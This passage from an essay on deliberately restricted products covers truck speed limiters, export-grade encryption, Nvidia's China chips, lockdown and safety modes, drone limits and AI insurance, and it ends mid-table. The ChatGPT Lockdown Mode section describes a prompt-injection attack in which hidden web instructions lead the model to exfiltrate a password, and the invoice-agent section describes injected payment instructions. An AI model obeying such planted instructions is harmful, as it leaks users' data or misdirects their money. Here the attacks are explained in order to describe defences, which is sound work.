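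When regulators returned to the idea in 2022, they received 15,638 comments, of which more than 15,000 included objections and only about 300 expressed support. People who expect to lose money are more likely to write in than motorists who might avoid a crash, so the comments are a poor measure of public opinion. But they show how much organised resistance a mandated cap can face when one group bears the costs and everyone else shares the benefits.

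The government dropped the proposal in July 2025. Its withdrawal notice, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), gives several reasons:

- The regulators couldn't tell whether the rule would cause more crashes than it prevented, since slower trucks might lead to more collisions with cars.
- Automatic emergency braking might prevent many of the same crashes.
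- The rule would undercut states that allow trucks to drive faster than 68 mph.
- The rule might conflict with federal law and with President Trump's deregulation orders.

Politics clearly mattered, but the uncertainty was real too. The notice adds that companies remain free to limit their own trucks.

By then the ATA had changed its position. FleetOwner reports that the ATA supported the withdrawal, as did the National Private Truck Council, most of whose members already used limiters. The council had worried about a single nationwide limit and wanted companies to have some say over the maximum speed. So companies that find a cap profitable may still oppose a law that would stop them from adjusting it.

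### Places that require limiters

Several governments made limiters compulsory for heavy trucks long before the American proposal failed. Hanowski and colleagues describe the main examples.

| Place | Start of the mandate | Limit for heavy trucks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 1990 | 100 km/h |
| European Union | Legislation adopted in 1992 | 90 km/h |
| Ontario and Quebec | 2009 | 105 km/h |

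In the United Kingdom, the crash involvement rate of trucks with speed limiters fell 26% between 1993, when the mandate took effect, and 2005. British officials thought limiters had played a significant part but accepted that other factors might have contributed. Better brakes, safer roads or changes in traffic could explain some of the fall. Comparing these trucks with similar ones without limiters would help separate the causes, but a mandate that covers every heavy truck leaves none to compare. A European Commission official said that truck accidents had fallen faster than those of vehicles in general, but that nobody could say how much of this was due to limiters.

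In 2025 the American regulators doubted whether the foreign figures applied to the United States, where the trucks and drivers are different. Their criticism is fair, but it casts more doubt on a precise estimate than on the claim that slower trucks do less damage.

Mandates keep customers from switching to vehicles without limiters only if the authorities enforce them. Ontario and Quebec required trucks from elsewhere to have a properly set limiter or transfer their freight at the border, so a customer couldn't hire a faster American company to drive all the way in. In Australia, officials estimated that owners had tampered with 10 to 30% of limiters, and that heavy-truck crashes would fall by 29% if all trucks with limiters obeyed speed limits. Later electronic systems made tampering harder.

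Limiters also delayed people in cars, whom they were protecting. A truck that can go only slightly faster than the one ahead takes a long time to overtake it, and a queue builds up behind. The UK responded by keeping heavy trucks to the inside lane of motorways, and Sweden banned them from overtaking on some roads.

### Which speed caps lasted

| Cap | Did it last? | Who gained most | Who gave something up |
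| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German 250 km/h agreement | On ordinary models, but not on many performance cars | Carmakers and autobahn drivers | Buyers of the fastest cars, until they could pay for more speed |
| Volvo's 180 km/h cap | Yes, so far | Perhaps Volvo's reputation and a few potential crash victims | Mainly Volvo drivers in Germany |
| Voluntary truck limiters | Yes, in many large fleets | Fleet owners, and probably other road users | Drivers paid by the mile |
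| Mandated truck limiters | Yes, where governments adopted them | Probably other road users, and companies that already drove slowly | Owner-operators and companies with urgent deliveries |

The two car caps lasted where hardly anyone would have driven faster than the cap. Competition weakened the German cap first among the customers who valued speed most, though few of them could often drive that fast. Truck limiters affected drivers every day but lasted because they saved money for the companies that bought the trucks or because the law required them. Other road users probably benefited, but none of the voluntary truck limiters depended on buyers' willingness to pay for other people's safety.

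## Export-grade encryption and export-grade chips

In the 1990s, American software companies weakened the encryption in products they sold abroad because the US government made weaker versions much easier to export. Since 2022, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has similarly slowed some of its chips so that it could keep selling them to China. Weakening these products gave the sellers legal access to a market, but hardly any customers wanted the weaker version for its own sake, unlike trucking companies, which limit their own trucks' speed to save fuel.

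### What a 40-bit key could protect

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to read it. An eavesdropper who doesn't have the key can try every possible one. A key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. At a billion guesses a second, trying every key would take this long:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
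| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10 billion trillion years |

On average, the eavesdropper finds the right key halfway through the search. A thousand computers working at that speed could try all the 56-bit keys in about 20 hours but would make no useful progress on a 128-bit key.

Diffie and Landau (2000) estimate in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. That might be long enough to protect messages that only need to stay secret briefly, but companies need to keep product plans and staff records secret for years.

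American law then treated encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a licence that named the product and the final customer, and could wait weeks or months for it. Software companies often sold through distributors and didn't know who the final customers were. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed on a quicker approval process with the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products could qualify if they used keys no longer than 40 bits and one of two approved algorithms, both RSA trade secrets. Companies could still sell stronger encryption inside the United States.

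### A cap that made the buyer less safe

The 40-bit limit helped American intelligence agencies read foreign messages, though even encryption that weak was a nuisance to them. Interception equipment has to sort messages in a fraction of a second, and Diffie and Landau point out that it can't do this well if many are encrypted, even weakly. They doubt that the limit pleased either side.

A government could argue that its spying protects the public from external harm, but the buyer got a product that criminals and competitors could also break into more easily. L, the loss that a cap saves the buyer, was therefore negative. A bank that turned down the weak version did so because it wanted more safety. Sales of 40-bit software are evidence of how much weakness customers will tolerate, but not of whether they would pay for safety.

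American customers often got weak encryption too, although no law required it. According to Diffie and Landau, a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A stronger version for the home market cost extra to develop, had to work with the export version, and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Diffie and Landau think companies would have accepted these drawbacks if Americans had demanded security strongly enough, but they hadn't.

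The government also tried offering strong encryption that only it could bypass. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, a standard with 80-bit keys, and federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. An outsider would have had about 17 million times as many keys to try as with the existing 56-bit standard. The government adopted the standard, but few customers did.

### How buyers and rivals responded

Banks were among the first to look elsewhere for stronger encryption, because anyone who can read online banking traffic can threaten customers' money. A 1998 report by an advisory group to the Commerce Department describes Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in the Netscape or Microsoft browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half the European internet banking market. Encryption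 brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, so the American companies had lost much more than encryption sales.

From 1997, the American government let eligible banks obtain certificates that switched export browsers to full-strength encryption on the banks' websites. This was an early form of trusted access. It helped banks but not small foreign shops that wanted to protect their customers' card numbers.

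In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University report, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones. Some of their makers warned on their websites that buying American could mean red tape and weak encryption.

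The count is imperfect evidence. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research. The team mainly added new products to an existing database and updated only some of the old entries, so a few of the 805 may no longer have been on sale. Hoffman and colleagues also counted products rather than sales, so a product with ten customers counts as much as one with a million. Still, 167 strong products were more than enough to give a determined buyer a choice.

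A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA was less alarming for American companies. Hoffman and colleagues quote its findings that American software still dominated world markets and remained the usual choice in countries where strong encryption wasn't available. But customers had no way to measure how strong a product was. They sometimes chose a foreign product because its label named a strong cipher, even if the product was less secure than claimed. This puts the honest seller of a capped product at a disadvantage, because buyers can see the cap but can't check whether a rival product is as strong as its label claims.

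The National Research Council, which advises the American government, published its own report in 1996 after 18 months of work. Its panel concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and that the export rules were holding back strong encryption within the United States. It recommended allowing exports of the 56-bit standard and relaxing the controls gradually, without abolishing them. Many of the panel's sixteen members were former officials, and critics of the controls had expected it to back the government.

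Lost sales were hard to count, since a company that bought a German product might not have bought an American one anyway. But the advisory group behind the Brokat example called the damage "palpable", because many business customers wouldn't consider software that lacked encryption.

### Why the government gave way

The government loosened the limit in stages. Late in 1996 it announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. In September 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products. By then, Diffie and Landau write, users around the world wanted 128 bits. Customers saw no reason to accept weak encryption when very strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run.

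The rules of 14 January 2000 largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export. A company could sell retail products abroad after a single government review, which was supposed to take 30 days. Products designed to protect large communications networks didn't count as retail. The rules for non-retail products depended mainly on the customer. Exporters could sell many of these products to foreign companies but not to foreign governments. The government thus largely dropped restrictions for ordinary customers but kept them where they mattered most to the intelligence agencies.

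Foreign competition and the courts both pressured the government. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that he had a free-speech right to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm online. He won in a federal district court and again on appeal. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the new rules came out before the rehearing and the court declared the case moot. The government therefore avoided a Supreme Court ruling that might have struck down its controls on source code.

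The lawsuit helps explain why the 2000 rules made special provision for published source code. Competition better explains why the government also freed finished commercial products, which weren't at issue in the case. A bill to relax the controls had passed five committees and was headed to the full House of Representatives when Vice President Al Gore announced the change in September 1999. Members of Congress had supported such bills partly because they feared American companies would lose out in electronic commerce. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

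The clearest sign of foreign influence came a few months later. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption controls among its members and close trading partners, and on 17 July the United States announced a similar relaxation for the same countries.

Competition was one of several causes. Diffie and Landau give most prominence to the internet, which created a huge demand for encryption and made software harder to keep inside a country. Programmers around the world could add strong encryption to open-source software regardless of American law. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, so those products had to be secure.

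The weak versions did harm long after the government lifted the limit on encryption strength. In 2015, researchers disclosed serious flaws in web security that existed because many browsers and websites still supported the old export-grade modes. The flaws put people at risk even if their software supported strong encryption.

### Chips slowed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, to slow the development of powerful AI there, including for military use. The rule covered only chips that both calculated very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing the connections without reducing the calculating speed.

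| Full version | Version for China | Main reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | A800 | Connection speed, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second |
| H100 | H800 | Connection speed, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second |
| H100 | H20 | Calculating speed, by about 85% |

Slower connections make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, which came close to the best American models of late 2024.

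In October 2023 the government closed this gap with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H800 had the same score because Nvidia had slowed only its connections to other chips. The new limit was 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area, so China lost access to the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 2,368. But its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model for customers, so the H20 was less of a handicap for that work than for training.

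Nvidia sold Chinese companies $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the American government began to require licences for them that month. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it no longer expected to use. The government agreed that summer to allow sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 contained a back door, which Nvidia denied, and officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

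Foreign governments and competitors spread similar suspicions about American encryption in the 1990s. A customer who knows that a foreign government shaped a product may well wonder what else that government asked for.

None of the three chips was sold continuously for much more than a year. Nvidia earned most by designing each chip close to the export limit, and American officials then decided it was too powerful. The government tightened the cap on chips, unlike the cap on encryption, which competition gradually eroded.

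### What Chinese companies bought, and what Beijing let in

American policy changed direction again in late 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an older chip, from the same generation as the H100, but its performance was not deliberately reduced. From January 2026, officials reviewed applications case by case. The chips, made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

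China's government then became the main obstacle. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission (AsiaOne (2026), *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Chinese officials wanted companies to run models on Chinese chips and keep the American ones for training.

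Beijing had good reason to worry about dependence, since Washington had already cut off three chips that Chinese companies relied on. But Chinese companies clearly wanted more computing power. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American law kept out of China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Scarcity and legal risk raise these prices, so they overstate what the extra performance is worth in an open market. Even so, buyers were evidently willing to pay a lot to avoid the limit.

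The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that didn't need a licence. The cards had a combined list price of over $35 billion. The companies wanted the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally get, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*. The orders don't necessarily show demand for a capped product, because a card can fall below an export limit without its maker having deliberately weakened it.

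The orders probably also overstate real demand. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10% of them, and a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to order more than it needs.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, didn't explain why. The loss was bearable because those sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported that quarter. The software companies of the 1990s made over half their sales abroad, so they had much more to lose from export limits.

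### The rules in late 2026

A limit on the chips that enter China doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting better ones elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, and training a model on them over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that the Commerce Department brought in on 19 November 2026 to prevent this. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

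The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States. The department said it was worried that chips sent there would end up in China. Two weeks later, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

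Encryption was much harder to contain than advanced chips are. Anyone could copy a program across a border in minutes, and a foreign programmer could write an equivalent from published research. Advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on specialised equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict. In November 2026, four years after the controls began, Chinese chips still couldn't do everything the H200 could.

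### When the capped version is the best one available

A limit that makes a product worth less to buyers can still bring in money if it opens a market that would otherwise be closed. As an example with invented figures, suppose a Chinese company is choosing between three chips.

| | Value to the buyer | Price | Buyer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full American chip | $40,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
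| Capped American chip | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Chinese chip | $13,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |

If all three chips are on sale, the company buys the full American chip, and the capped chip would have to cost less than $5,000 to compete with it. If export law removes the full chip from the market, the company buys the capped one at $12,000, and Nvidia could charge nearly $15,000 before the Chinese chip became the better deal. Removing the full chip roughly triples the price Nvidia can charge for the capped one, even though the buyer likes the cap no more than before.

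The seller's position depends on how good the buyer's remaining alternatives are. If the Chinese chip improves until it is worth $17,000, the buyer gains $9,000 from it and stops buying the capped chip, unless Nvidia cuts the capped chip's price below $11,000. Brokat's customers had a similar choice in the 1990s. They couldn't easily get strong encryption in an American browser, but they could get it from Brokat, a German company, so export law drove them to a competitor.

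Anthropic could require vetting for Mythos 5, but it couldn't stop Fable 5's customers from buying GPT-5.5. Anthropic's cap was therefore more like the limit on encryption than the limit on chips. The American government could change that by applying the same limit to every seller. But when it used its export powers on AI models in June 2026, it removed only Anthropic's models from the market.

Chip sales to China are poor evidence that customers would choose a capped AI model when they had alternatives. Nvidia's H20 earned billions of dollars because Chinese companies couldn't legally import a better Nvidia chip. Nvidia would rather sell the full version. It called the export limits "outdated" in October 2026, even as customers were ordering more of its export-compliant cards than it could make.

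## Products sold in a restricted version for safety

Some companies offer a restricted version of an ordinary product and openly present it as safer. People mostly accept these versions to protect themselves, to control what somebody else does with the product, or to meet a legal condition. They can often switch the limit off, which Fable 5's customers and Nvidia's Chinese buyers couldn't do. Being able to switch it off easily could make the limit pointless, or it could be why people are willing to try it.

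### Windows in S mode

In 2017 Microsoft introduced Windows 10 S, a version of Windows that ran only apps from Microsoft's own store. This made it harder for malicious software to get onto a PC. It also benefited Microsoft commercially by steering people towards its store and web browser. The restriction came with the computer by default, and buyers who didn't want it had to remove it.

In February 2018, Thurrott's *Windows 10 S is Dead, Long Live S Mode* described internal Microsoft documents that showed how many people did. On PCs from other manufacturers, 60% of users kept the restricted version. Among those who left, 60% did so within 24 hours. Among those who were still using it after a week, 83% stayed. If all three figures describe the same group, they imply this pattern:

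| What users did | Share of all users |
| --- | --- |
| Left within a day | 24% |
| Left later in the first week | About 4% |
| Left after the first week | About 12% |
| Stayed | 60% |

Many of those who left on the first day probably found that a program they wanted wasn't in the store. Some of the 60% who stayed may have valued the security, but others may never have noticed the limit. Some may not have had a choice, because Microsoft lets organisations keep their devices in S mode. The figures also cover less than a year of sales and only cheap PCs, because Microsoft left out its own Surface Laptop.

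Microsoft had planned to charge $49 for switching from Windows 10 S to the full Pro edition after 31 March 2018, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft To Add Windows 10 S Mode to All Editions* (2018). Buyers could then have paid to remove the restriction, as they can with a damaged good. But in March 2018 Microsoft made it free to leave S mode in every edition and said it expected most customers to stay in it.

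However, users can't return to S mode after leaving it, so anyone who needs even one unapproved program permanently loses the protection. A reader who commented on the Thurrott article wanted to install embroidery software on a parent's PC and then turn S mode on to protect it, which Microsoft doesn't allow.

S mode still exists, but on fewer computers. According to Microsoft's *About Windows 11 in S mode*, only the Home edition of Windows 11 offers it, so people with the Pro, Enterprise or Education edition of Windows 10 had to leave S mode to upgrade. Microsoft launched Windows 11 SE, a more restricted edition for schools, in 2021 on cheap laptops, including a $249 Microsoft model, and set October 2026 as the end of support. TechRepublic's *Windows 11 SE* describes both products as attempts to compete with Google's Chromebooks, so security was not Microsoft's only aim.

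### Apple's and ChatGPT's lockdown modes

Apple's Lockdown Mode, launched in 2022, protects people against spyware that governments buy from private companies. It blocks most message attachments other than images, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from people the owner has never contacted. The mode is free and optional. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* tells customers to use it only if they think they may be a target, and Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* describes the intended users as "very few individuals".

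Apple discourages people who are unlikely to be attacked from using Lockdown Mode because they would lose more in features than they would gain in protection. Suppose an attack would cost its victim $500,000, the mode would prevent it, and the lost features are worth $250 a year. The mode is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack each year. Without the mode, a reporter with a 1% chance would expect to lose $5,000 a year, while someone with a one-in-a-million chance would expect to lose 50 cents.

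Some of the people at risk do seem to want Apple's Lockdown Mode. Access Now, a digital rights group, runs a security helpline for activists and journalists. Its *Information about Apple Lockdown Mode* welcomes the protection and notes that some of the limits block routes attackers had already used successfully. The mode is free, but Access Now adds that many of the people it helps can't afford Apple devices.

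Apple doesn't seem to publish how many people use Lockdown Mode. Low uptake wouldn't mean it had failed, because Apple built it for a small group and most customers can ignore it. Apple still offers the mode four years after launch. Large employers were not an obvious market, since at launch the mode didn't work with the software they often use to manage staff phones, according to Axios' *Apple's "lockdown mode" highlights security tradeoffs* (2022).

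OpenAI has since added an optional mode with the same name to ChatGPT, first for business, education and health-care accounts in February 2026 and then for personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as trading some functionality for stricter protection, so the limit on capability is explicit.

Lockdown Mode defends ChatGPT against prompt injection. An attacker might hide instructions on a web page for ChatGPT to find a password in the user's connected email and open a web address containing it, which would send the password to the attacker's server. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so the request never reaches that server. The mode also turns off Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user.

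OpenAI warns that hidden instructions can still make an answer wrong in *Lockdown Mode*, and that data could leak through other apps the user has connected. The mode also doesn't limit network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

Willison (2026) likes the design because it relies on fixed rules rather than on an AI that looks for attacks, which could itself be fooled. But he points out that the design's existence implies ChatGPT's normal settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. Any company that sells a safer version has the problem of admitting that the ordinary one is less safe.

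OpenAI charges nothing for the mode, even on free accounts, and did not say how many people use it. It says most users don't need it. The mode's availability shows that OpenAI expects some customers to accept a weaker product for their own protection, but not that they would pay for one. Better defences could make the mode unnecessary. OpenAI now puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some features that connect its products to the internet, and plans to remove each label once it considers the feature safe enough for general use.

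### Limits chosen for somebody else

Parents will pay for a phone that does less if it is for their children. Gabb, an American company, sells children's phones with no web browser or social media. The price also covers the handset and phone service, so it isn't a measure of what the limits alone are worth. Volvo's Care Key, which lets owners lower a car's top speed before lending it out, also appeals to buyers who want to control how someone else uses a product.

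OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, had sued the company a month earlier. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice and image generation. If the child unlinks the accounts, OpenAI notifies the parent.

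These controls help only families who set them up. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages and applying stricter settings by default to accounts it thought belonged to people under 18. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age to get the full version. Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, had gone further in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. Several families had sued it too, and the lawsuits gave both companies a reason to impose limits without waiting for teenagers to ask for them.

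Study modes are much easier to bypass. The one OpenAI introduced in July 2025 asks questions and gives hints instead of supplying the answer. Students can turn it off at any time, and at launch neither parents nor schools could lock it on. That is fine for students who want to learn the material, but a school that pays for the account gets less control than it might want, because a student with an essay due can turn the mode off and ask for a finished draft.

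An employer's administrator can assign staff to ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, and those staff can't leave it until a workspace owner removes them. The administrator also decides which outside apps ChatGPT may use for them and what it may do in each one. For instance, ChatGPT could be allowed to read a customer's order but not change it.

OpenAI treats reading from trusted apps as less risky than writing to them. It recommends that companies allow write actions only if they are confident that nobody untrustworthy can see the result. Reading still carries some risk, because an agent that can open confidential files could leak them.

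A company can limit an agent further by allowing it only a fixed series of steps. An agent that handles invoices might read each one, compare it with the order and send any mismatch to a clerk. If an invoice contained hidden instructions to pay £50,000 into a new account, the agent couldn't follow them, because none of its steps involves making a payment.

The company can estimate how much work this limit adds. If 900 of 1,000 invoices go through automatically and a clerk spends ten minutes on each of the other 100, the limit adds about 17 hours of work. The company can compare the cost of that time with the losses it expects from wrong payments.

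### Limits that earn legal permission

Some people buy a restricted motorcycle because they aren't yet allowed to ride the full version. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an A2 licence covers motorcycles of up to 35 kW (47 horsepower). A dealer can restrict a more powerful model to that level if its original power is no more than 70 kW. After two years the rider can qualify for a full licence and remove the restriction.

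A motorcycle power restrictor is more attractive to buyers because it is easy to remove. Suppose a new rider could buy a small motorcycle and lose £1,500 by trading it in two years later, or buy a larger one and pay a dealer £300 to fit and later remove a restrictor. The second choice saves £1,200, even if the rider wanted full power all along. The law discourages riders from removing the restrictor early, because they would no longer have the right licence and might lose their insurance cover.

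Drone makers design products around legal limits too. The United States requires owners to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams, and those drones must broadcast their identity and position by radio, which is called Remote ID. Lighter drones flown for fun are exempt, so manufacturers build popular models that weigh 249 grams. When DJI, the leading drone maker, launched the Mavic Mini in 2019, Japan's rules began at 200 grams. DJI gave the Japanese version a smaller battery, which reduced its weight to 199 grams and its flight time from 30 minutes to 18. Japanese buyers gave up flight time in return for permission, which is A in the buyer's calculation.

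Light drones have sold well. FPV UK, a hobbyists' association, thinks drones under 250 grams probably make up most of the British fleet. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that the Mini 4 Pro, one of DJI's light models, made up 19% of drones detected in the US. The true share may be higher, because the researchers relied on Remote ID signals, which many light drones don't have to send. But people also like small drones because they are cheap and easy to carry.

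The weight limit gives outsiders some protection, since a lighter drone does less damage when it hits something, but a collision can still do harm. In January 2025 a DJI drone punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting wildfires near Los Angeles, and the plane was out of service for several days. According to IDGA's *DJI removes key flight restriction software in US*, the drone weighed less than 250 grams.

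Manufacturers also kept improving light drones without making them heavier. FPV UK says that these drones were mostly basic when the British rules were written but have become very capable camera drones. In January 2026, Britain lowered the weight at which pilots must take an online test from 250 to 100 grams. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* (2025) estimates that this could affect up to 500,000 people. The new threshold replaces a vaguer exemption for "toy" drones, according to the Authority's *Review of UK UAS Regulation*. Buyers who had chosen a 249-gram drone to avoid the test lost that benefit, much as Nvidia's export chips lost their market when the American government changed its limit.

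### Why DJI removed its no-fly zones

From 2013, DJI also used geofencing, which relies on satellite positioning, to keep its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. No law required this. The restriction protected airline passengers and other third parties but inconvenienced DJI and its customers.

In January 2025 DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. It had begun to do the same in Europe a year earlier. DJI (2025) said aviation rules and public awareness had developed since 2013, and that the pilot should bear final responsibility.

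A large part of the problem was that the restriction blocked legitimate flights. A pilot with a good reason to fly near an airport could get instant approval through the government's automated system, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to unlock the drone. DJI says this delayed businesses and emergency services. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said in an Associated Press story carried by The Independent (2025) that staff had to review every application individually. DJI processed more than a million in a year. Reviewing a million applications at an assumed three minutes each would take 50,000 hours.

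AI companies could have the same trouble as DJI with trusted access. Reviewing requests is manageable when a few hundred organisations apply, but much less so if a cap blocks millions of ordinary users who each want an exception. DJI could have reduced the work by automatically unlocking drones for pilots who already had government approval.

Welsh also said that no other manufacturer used geofencing and no government rule required it. Competition probably doesn't explain why DJI removed its no-fly zones, though. DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected in the American data, so there is little sign that the restrictions had driven customers away. It could probably have kept the zones, but its large market share gave it no reason to maintain a protection that neither customers nor regulators rewarded.

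Brendan Schulman, Welsh's predecessor, criticized the decision as a "remarkable shift in drone safety strategy". The collision near Los Angeles drew attention to the decision, but the American update can't have caused the collision, which happened four days earlier. DJI said there was no evidence of greater risk in Europe after the earlier change there.

Reports of drones near American airports don't show what effect DJI's change had. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 617 sightings for April to June 2025 and 601 for the same months of 2026, but both periods came after the change. Pilots' reports are also unreliable. In June 2026 one pilot reported hitting a drone near New York, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

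Warnings might still prevent many accidental flights. As an invented example, suppose pilots would otherwise make 1,000 flights a year into restricted airspace, 900 of them by mistake. A warning that prevents 80% of the mistakes and none of the deliberate flights leaves 280 flights, while a block that prevents 95% of both leaves 50. Replacing the block with a warning could therefore work well for careless pilots and badly for reckless ones. Experts quoted in The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* suggested that the government consider requiring every manufacturer to use geofencing, which would also end DJI's disadvantage.

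### Does easy removal destroy a cap?

| Limit | Why people have it | Who can remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows S mode | Default on some new PCs | The owner, permanently, unless an organisation prevents it |
| Apple's Lockdown Mode | Optional | The owner |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, personal accounts | Optional | The user, even for a single chat |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, managed business accounts | The employer assigns it | The workspace owner |
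| ChatGPT's stricter settings for teenagers | Default, introduced after a lawsuit | Adults who prove their age |
| Study mode | Optional | The pupil |
| A2 motorcycle restriction | Legal condition | The owner, lawfully only with a full licence |
| DJI's no-fly zones, before the change | Default, chosen by the maker | DJI, on request |

Making a limit easy to turn off does little harm when it protects the person who controls the switch. A spy can't turn off Lockdown Mode on a reporter's phone from outside, and the reporter has no reason to help. An easy switch may even increase total protection. Someone who needs live web access in 5 of every 100 chats can use ChatGPT's switch to keep the protection on for the other 95. If they had to choose one setting for all their chats, they might leave the protection off. The five unprotected chats may be the most dangerous, though, because they use the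 live web.

The S mode figures show that a restricted product can keep users even when they can leave the restricted mode for free, but they don't show whether the free exit attracted anyone. OpenAI could test that by offering the single-chat switch to a random half of the people who turn on Lockdown Mode. If more of that half than of the other half still had the mode on three months later, and they used it for most of their chats, then making the cap easy to remove would have made it more acceptable.

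A safety limit has a serious weakness if the person it is supposed to restrain can switch it off. A pupil can leave study mode to get an essay written, and a reckless drone pilot can dismiss a warning. An optional filter on weapons biology would be useless because a terrorist would turn it off.

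## How insurers treat restricted AI

An insurer could encourage a company to keep its AI's limits on by charging less while they are on or refusing to pay for losses that happen while they are off. Some insurers now ask how a company controls its AI before offering coverage. None appears to publish a discount for using a less capable model.

### How an insurer sets a premium

To price a policy, a liability insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. It adds its running costs and a charge for uncertainty. That charge covers the return investors want on the money the insurer has to hold in reserve for years when claims are worse than expected.

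Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI agent to approve payments, and each has a 2% chance a year of a mistake that costs $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000 per firm, and the insurer's running costs add $3,000. If the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer expects about 20 claims a year and gets more than 34 less than once every 500 years. A reserve of $7 million on top of the expected $10 million would cover almost any year.

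Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the 2% is the chance of a defect that hits all of them at once. The expected loss is the same, but if the defect occurs, the insurer owes every firm in the same year. The table assumes that investors want a 10% annual return on the reserve.

| | Unrelated mistakes | One shared defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
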